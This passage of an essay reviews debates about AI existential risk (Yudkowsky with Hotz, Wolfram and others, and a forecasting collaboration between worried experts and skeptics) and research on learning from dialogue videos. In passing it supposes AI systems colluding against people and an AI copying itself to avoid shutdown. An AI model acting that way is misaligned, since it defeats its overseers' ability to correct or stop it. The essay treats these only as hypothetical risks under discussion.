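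Yudkowsky then argued with Shah, and complained that optimists keep their proposals vague. Someone who talks about "an AGI that just helps humans" can picture it designing factories when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. This is a good reason to insist on concrete examples, and Shah supplied one. In his story, people recklessly accept a risk of perhaps 5% and have no good reason to expect to survive, but they do survive because their AIs happen to become useful before starting to plan in dangerous ways. Shah was trying to find out why Yudkowsky was nearly certain of disaster and not just worried about it, and he explained to readers that he wasn't recommending what the people in the story did.

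Even a conversation with a real opponent can contain fictional evidence. At one point Yudkowsky jokingly called himself a time traveler from a world where alignment had turned out to be hard, and a reader complained that it took effort not to believe this fictional witness.

### Readers who were persuaded and stuck

One reader thought the first log might be the best of MIRI's dialogues but found its argument "kind of closed off." The reader agreed with Yudkowsky but felt that anyone who did would have much less idea what to work on. The reader also thought that many people's jobs and funding depended on his being wrong, so the field might be unable to take his arguments fully into account. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was basically right but argued his case poorly.

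A third reader couldn't see why alignment should be harder to learn than competence. If developers reward an AI for good behavior while they can still judge it, the reader asked, why wouldn't the good behavior continue, just as the competence does? Someone replied that almost any difficult long-term task rewards competence, but very few rewards favor exactly the behavior people want. After thinking about how power changes people, the reader moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo had been able to anticipate this doubt, but someone else could answer it because the log was published.

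### Debating on camera

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and their fellow researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and afterward 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell still won, because the winner is the side that gains votes. The totals don't show how many people changed their minds, since they would be the same if 10% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 7% had switched the other way.

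Two months later, Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz said he was glad they had found a real point of disagreement, which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, for example, two players might each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray each other. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Hotz thinks superintelligent AIs would also end up betraying each other, while Yudkowsky thinks they would find a way to cooperate.

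If AIs can trust one another, they could act together against people. Otherwise, they might keep one another in check. Hotz traced the disagreement to what AIs will look like inside. An AI built as a formal system might be able to prove to another that it will keep an agreement, but he expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices."

Yudkowsky's 2024 discussion with the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram lasted several hours, and many listeners found the first hour exasperating. When Yudkowsky said that an AI might do bad things, Wolfram asked what "bad" means. He also asked what it means for a machine to want something, and digressed into the physics of quarks. One listener complained that Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had written thousands of words about in 2008.

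In the second hour, Wolfram's questions became more relevant. He considered how small accidents of training could give an AI goals that nobody intended, and asked whether a goal chosen at random would usually be lethal. He suspected it wouldn't, and compared goals to the possible shapes of mollusk shells, most of which turn out to suit some way of life. One of Yudkowsky's invented skeptics probably wouldn't have said this. It comes from Wolfram's own interests, and it challenges the claim that almost every goal would lead an AI to kill us. The analogy has a weakness, however, because a mollusk with an odd shell doesn't become powerful enough to transform its environment.

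By the end, Wolfram said he could be convinced but couldn't think all this through in real time. Some people on Twitter nevertheless said Yudkowsky had lost badly. Another listener found it useful to see somebody meet the arguments for the first time, since most debaters repeat what they already think. This listener gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose frontier AI research within 18 months.

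The worst case came in May 2026, when an anonymous person who claimed to direct an AI lab paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. Shapira (2026) explained in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky* that Yudkowsky wanted people to have a way to show they were serious about debating him. Liron Shapira, who was to host the debate, said the money was already in escrow.

The challenger forfeited at the start but kept talking for most of an hour, and spent much of that time demanding that Yudkowsky condemn violence against AI researchers, which he did repeatedly. Instead of explaining the objections to Yudkowsky's views, the challenger told viewers to ask their AI assistants who disagreed with him and why. One viewer took the suggestion and had an AI model check the whole debate. According to the model, the challenger had exaggerated how well anyone understands the inside of a language model, and Yudkowsky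 had wrongly described such models as nothing but matrix multiplication. Yudkowsky had conceded his mistake during the debate, but nobody checked most of the other claims until afterward.

Shapira titled one part of a follow-up episode of *Doom Debates!* "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged," quoting a viewer. *Please be serious*, by someone who shares Yudkowsky's worries, complained about the challenger's yelling, swearing and interruptions, but agreed with the challenger that Yudkowsky might have been wrong to take part. The critic also disliked Yudkowsky's steampunk costume and asked him to stop making public appearances and stick to writing. Having a real opponent does not guarantee a good argument, and the $10,000 showed only that this challenger badly wanted to take part.

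### Letting both sides edit

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and plex, who writes about AI safety, agreed to jointly edit the transcript of their call and publish it only when both were happy with it. Tang accepted joint editing because plex worried that describing some futures in too much detail might help bring them about.

The result still contains real disagreement. Tang thought AIs with firm limits could be better business than AIs without them, so that building the unlimited kind would come to seem as irresponsible as making Freon, a gas that damaged the ozone layer. plex replied that unlimited systems would earn more. When Tang asked why companies had stopped making Freon, plex said they had fairly good replacements. Tang answered that the replacements weren't ready when governments agreed to phase out Freon, and that the deadline had forced companies to develop them.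 plex still doubted that this would work for a technology as valuable as AI.

Such a transcript makes an argument easy to follow, but it is a poor way to judge how well anyone argues under pressure, because readers can't see what the two removed. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the two guests first debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI, then had to steelman each other's views, attack their own and look for a solution together. Each guest could correct the other's steelman of his view.

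### Eight weeks, 22 people and one percentage point

The most thorough attempt to get real opponents to understand each other took place in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking. The worried group were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were AI experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

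| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

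The worried group's estimate began 250 times as high as the skeptics' and ended about 170 times as high. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think the groups simply failed to understand each other, since each could summarize the other's case well. However, a commenter noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

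Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would greatly surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

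The participants also looked for cruxes they could check by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 of its 22.7 percentage points.

An invented example shows why this is so hard. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and would raise it to 26% if METR found these abilities and lower it to 14% if it didn't. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, she expects to end up where she began, since (26 + 14)/2 = 20. A skeptic who thinks there is only a 10% chance of finding them expects her to end up at

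0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 14% = 15.2%.

Learning the answer to a question can be expected to bring two people's views closer only if they disagree beforehand about what the answer will be. These groups agreed about much of what would happen by 2030 and disagreed mostly about what would follow.

They also trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them. One commenter thought the worried group had to use theoretical arguments because they were predicting something that had never happened. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any more reliable. They added that a long argument's failure to sway people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. This challenges dialogues like Yudkowsky's, which are mostly long theoretical arguments, though people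 who are good at predicting elections and wars may not be good at making predictions about superintelligence.

The study was later published in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. Most of its forecasting questions won't have answers until 2030. Adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom end with one side giving in. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent had learned when a rival's intuition holds and when their own does, which is more than most authors learn from an invented opponent.

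## Experiments on learning from dialogues

The debaters and forecasters were trying to change an opponent's mind. A reader of an invented dialogue only watches one character correct another, and physics teachers have tested how much students learn from watching such corrections.

### A juggling ball

Derek Muller and colleagues at the University of Sydney started with quantum tunneling, in which a particle gets through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. *Conceptual change through vicarious learning in an authentic physics setting* (Muller, Sharma and colleagues, 2007) compared a plain video explanation with a conversation between a tutor and a student who had common misconceptions. Students learned more from the conversation.

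A larger experiment separated the effect of discussing mistakes from the effect of dialogue. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, gave first-year students one of four videos about Newton's first two laws of motion. All four contained the same correct physics. One was a short lecture, and another was the same lecture with interesting extras that weren't on the test. In the refutation video, the lecturer also described common mistakes and explained why they are wrong. In the dialogue video, a student made those mistakes and a tutor helped the student correct them.

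For example, the student in the dialogue thinks that a juggler's hand gives a ball an upward force, which fades until it exactly balances gravity at the top. The tutor asks why the ball doesn't then keep doing what it is doing. If the forces balanced when the ball stopped at the top, it would stay there. In fact, once the ball leaves the hand, gravity is the only force on it (ignoring the air). Its upward speed is v = v₀ − gt, where v₀ is its speed on leaving the hand, g is the strength of gravity and t is the time since it left. The speed passes through zero at the top while the force stays the same, and the student has confused speed with force.

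Muller and colleagues began with 678 students but kept 364 after removing those who didn't finish, watched more than one video, rushed the test or already knew nearly everything. Each student answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after watching a video.

| Video | Length | Students | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 7:02 | 91 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with extras | 11:22 | 95 | 2.41 |
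| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 4.77 |

Researchers often express such differences as an effect size, d = (M₁ − M₂)/s, where M₁ and M₂ are the groups' averages and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Muller and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.83 for the dialogue and 0.79 for the refutation, each compared with the short lecture. Both are large for a video of about ten minutes. Extra viewing time can't explain the dialogue's advantage, because the lecture with extras was equally long and its viewers learned only half as much.

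The second speaker added very little, with the dialogue only 0.36 marks ahead of the refutation, an effect size of about 0.08. With groups this small, the true difference could be anything from about 0.9 marks in the refutation's favor to 1.6 in the dialogue's. Still, the experiment gives authors no reason to think they need a character to voice a mistake. They can describe the mistake and answer it themselves, as Turing did with his nine objections, which also avoids the complaint that the character is a fool.

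Even the large gains left many students confused. Among those with the least physics background, the median score after watching was 23%.

### Why a mistake might help

The usual explanation for results like these is that viewers recognize their own idea in the student's mistake, see it fail and become dissatisfied with it. Michelene Chi, a learning scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the results have a different cause.

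Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 40 undergraduates, working in pairs, watched videos about diffusion, the way dye spreads through water. Beginners often imagine that the molecules are trying to spread out evenly, when each one moves at random. Half the pairs watched a tutor teaching a student, and half watched a tutor lecturing. Each pair had a workbook to fill in together.

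On 11 questions about unfamiliar situations, the students who watched dialogues improved about as much as the students whom the tutors had taught in person. Those who watched lectures didn't improve significantly. Chi and colleagues print an effect size of 0.07 for the difference between the two groups of viewers, but this looks like a misprint. Their test statistic of t = 2.05, with 20 people in each group, implies

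d = t × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.65.

The tutors covered fewer concepts in the dialogues than in the lectures, 10.9 on average against 14.5, but the dialogue viewers discussed the material more. Each person watching a dialogue made about 45 relevant comments to their partner, compared with 28 for a lecture. The dialogue pairs worked out about 17 of the 22 workbook answers themselves and copied the rest, while the lecture pairs worked out about 11. The dialogue pairs also talked about what the student in the video had said twice as often as what the tutor had said, and they commented more after the student made a mistake.

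Chi and colleagues therefore suggest that seeing somebody struggle makes viewers try harder, and that this effort teaches them more than the correction itself does. Their evidence against the usual explanation is that pairs who saw more mistakes, or more feedback from the tutor, didn't learn significantly more. But they compared only ten pairs. The correlation between mistakes and learning was 0.31, and the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the usual explanation could easily be right as well.

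If effort matters as much as Chi thinks, someone who reads a long dialogue without a workbook or a partner may miss much of the benefit. Readers who argue in the comments probably come closest to Chi's pairs, especially those who wrote better lines for the Owners or for Alfonso.

### Trying it in real courses

The advantage of dialogues has been less reliable outside the laboratory. Chi also co-authored three studies of real courses, and their results conflict.

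Ding, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Failure to replicate using dialogue videos in learning*, found no significant difference between dialogues and lectures in a biology course. Ding, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from error episodes in dialogue-videos*, studied the mistakes made by the student in the dialogue. In a physiology course, 217 students watched four weeks of dialogues and four weeks of lectures, in one order or the other. On quiz questions about the topics of those mistakes, the 217 students averaged 82% after dialogues and 80% after lectures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

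Students with high grades seemed to benefit from dialogues, scoring 88% after them and 84% after lectures, while the others scored about 76% either way. This is weak evidence, because Ding and colleagues found the difference by searching for a grade cutoff after their main test for such a pattern had come out negative. But the pattern would make sense. They report that most students preferred the lectures, mainly because the mistakes in the dialogues confused them, and a confused student needs some knowledge of the subject to recover. Some readers of "The Rocket Alignment Problem" were similarly confused because they never realized that its characters lacked calculus.

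The choice of students may also have affected the results. The four students in the physiology dialogues had passed the course the year before, three of them with an A, so they may have made fewer mistakes than a typical viewer would, or more sophisticated ones.

A later attempt found an advantage for dialogues. In *Learning from watching dialog and monolog videos in online STEM courses*, Qian, Hong and Chi (2024) tested 416 biology students and 74 calculus students, who all completed worksheets as they watched. The biology students averaged 69% after dialogues and 66% after lectures, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The calculus students averaged 58% and 46%, a difference of roughly 0.65 standard deviations. However, the dialogues were about 40% longer than the lectures, and the study had no padded lecture like Muller's, so it is unclear how much the extra time contributed.

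### Answering the objection

Researchers have much more evidence about refutation in writing. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 294 results from 71 articles on refutation texts, which state a common mistake, say that it is wrong and give the correct account. It found that these texts consistently corrected misconceptions better than other texts did. None of the 26 features of the texts, readers and studies that it checked, including whether the topic was controversial, reliably changed the size of the advantage. An earlier meta-analysis of 33 studies, which the paper cites, found a moderate effect.

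Some researchers worried that stating a mistake would spread it to readers who had never heard of it, but Danielson and colleagues say such effects are rare and small. Vagueness may be a bigger risk. Muller and colleagues mention a study in which some students found support for their misconceptions in refutation texts that weren't direct enough.

Correcting one mistaken belief may also leave the rest of a reader's thinking unchanged. Danielson and colleagues point out that someone can learn that Covid-19 vaccines don't cause infertility without understanding viruses any better. Similarly, a reader who stops believing that we can always unplug a dangerous AI may still expect developers to learn enough from weaker systems.

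Those studies measured learning, whereas research on persuasion measures whether a message changes people's opinions. According to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants in a 1999 review. Outside advertising, messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive and more credible than messages that ignored the other side. Messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than those that ignored the other side.

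Davis let Simplicia make points that Doomimir couldn't answer, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how Open Philanthropy would reply about Go. Both choices were fair to the other side, but O'Keefe's results suggest that leaving an objection unanswered usually makes an author less persuasive. An author who wants only to persuade therefore has an incentive to include the objections that are easy to refute and leave out the rest, which is likely to produce a weak man.

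The incentive is probably small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to answer the other side and whether to tell a story. The typical advantage of the better option was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to an effect size of 0.2. This advantage was also unreliable. If an option's average advantage is 0.10, but its true advantage varies between situations with a standard deviation of 0.15, it will be the worse choice in about a quarter of them. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying the circumstances more closely didn't solve this problem.

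### Correcting people who are right

None of these studies tested a dialogue about AI risk. Most used topics such as force and diffusion, where the researchers knew the right answer. Even on a controversial topic such as vaccines, the researchers could rely on a scientific consensus. In a dialogue about AI risk, the skeptic's "mistake" may be a view that well-informed people hold, and it may turn out to be true.

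Both explanations of why dialogues teach apply even when the correction is false. A reader can recognize an idea, watch it fail in the story and give it up, even if it failed only because the author defended it poorly. In this way, Salviati could have taught Galileo's readers the false idea that the Moon has nothing to do with the tides.

A false lesson can also be hard to undo. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people, found that corrections greatly reduced belief in false information. But people who had received both the false information and the correction still believed the false information more than people who had received neither, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The false belief persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons for it. If Chi is right that dialogues work by making people think harder, a dialogue's false moral might be especially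 hard to correct.

The skeptic also has to voice a doubt that readers have. Muller had decades of research on what students get wrong about motion, and parts of the dialogue came from interviews with a real student. Writers on AI have comments and conversations, but no comparable catalog of what newcomers believe. Chi and colleagues think viewers find a fellow beginner easier to follow than an expert because beginners understand the subject in similar ways. That advantage probably disappears if the character is so foolish that readers don't see themselves in him, as several readers complained about Mr. Humman.

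An experiment on the AI dialogues would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take one dialogue, rewrite it as a plain explanation and as an essay that states and answers the same doubts, and give each newcomer one version at random. They should test separately whether readers can explain the argument and whether they believe it, since a reader may understand an argument perfectly and still reject it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, they would need about

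n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

readers for each version. That is only about 25 if the effect is as large as Muller's 0.8, but about 2,450 if it is as small as the 0.08 between Muller's dialogue and refutation.

An experiment would also benefit from an equally skillful dialogue in which an optimist corrects a mistaken pessimist. If the two dialogues moved readers equally far in opposite directions, we couldn't use their persuasiveness to judge which author was right.
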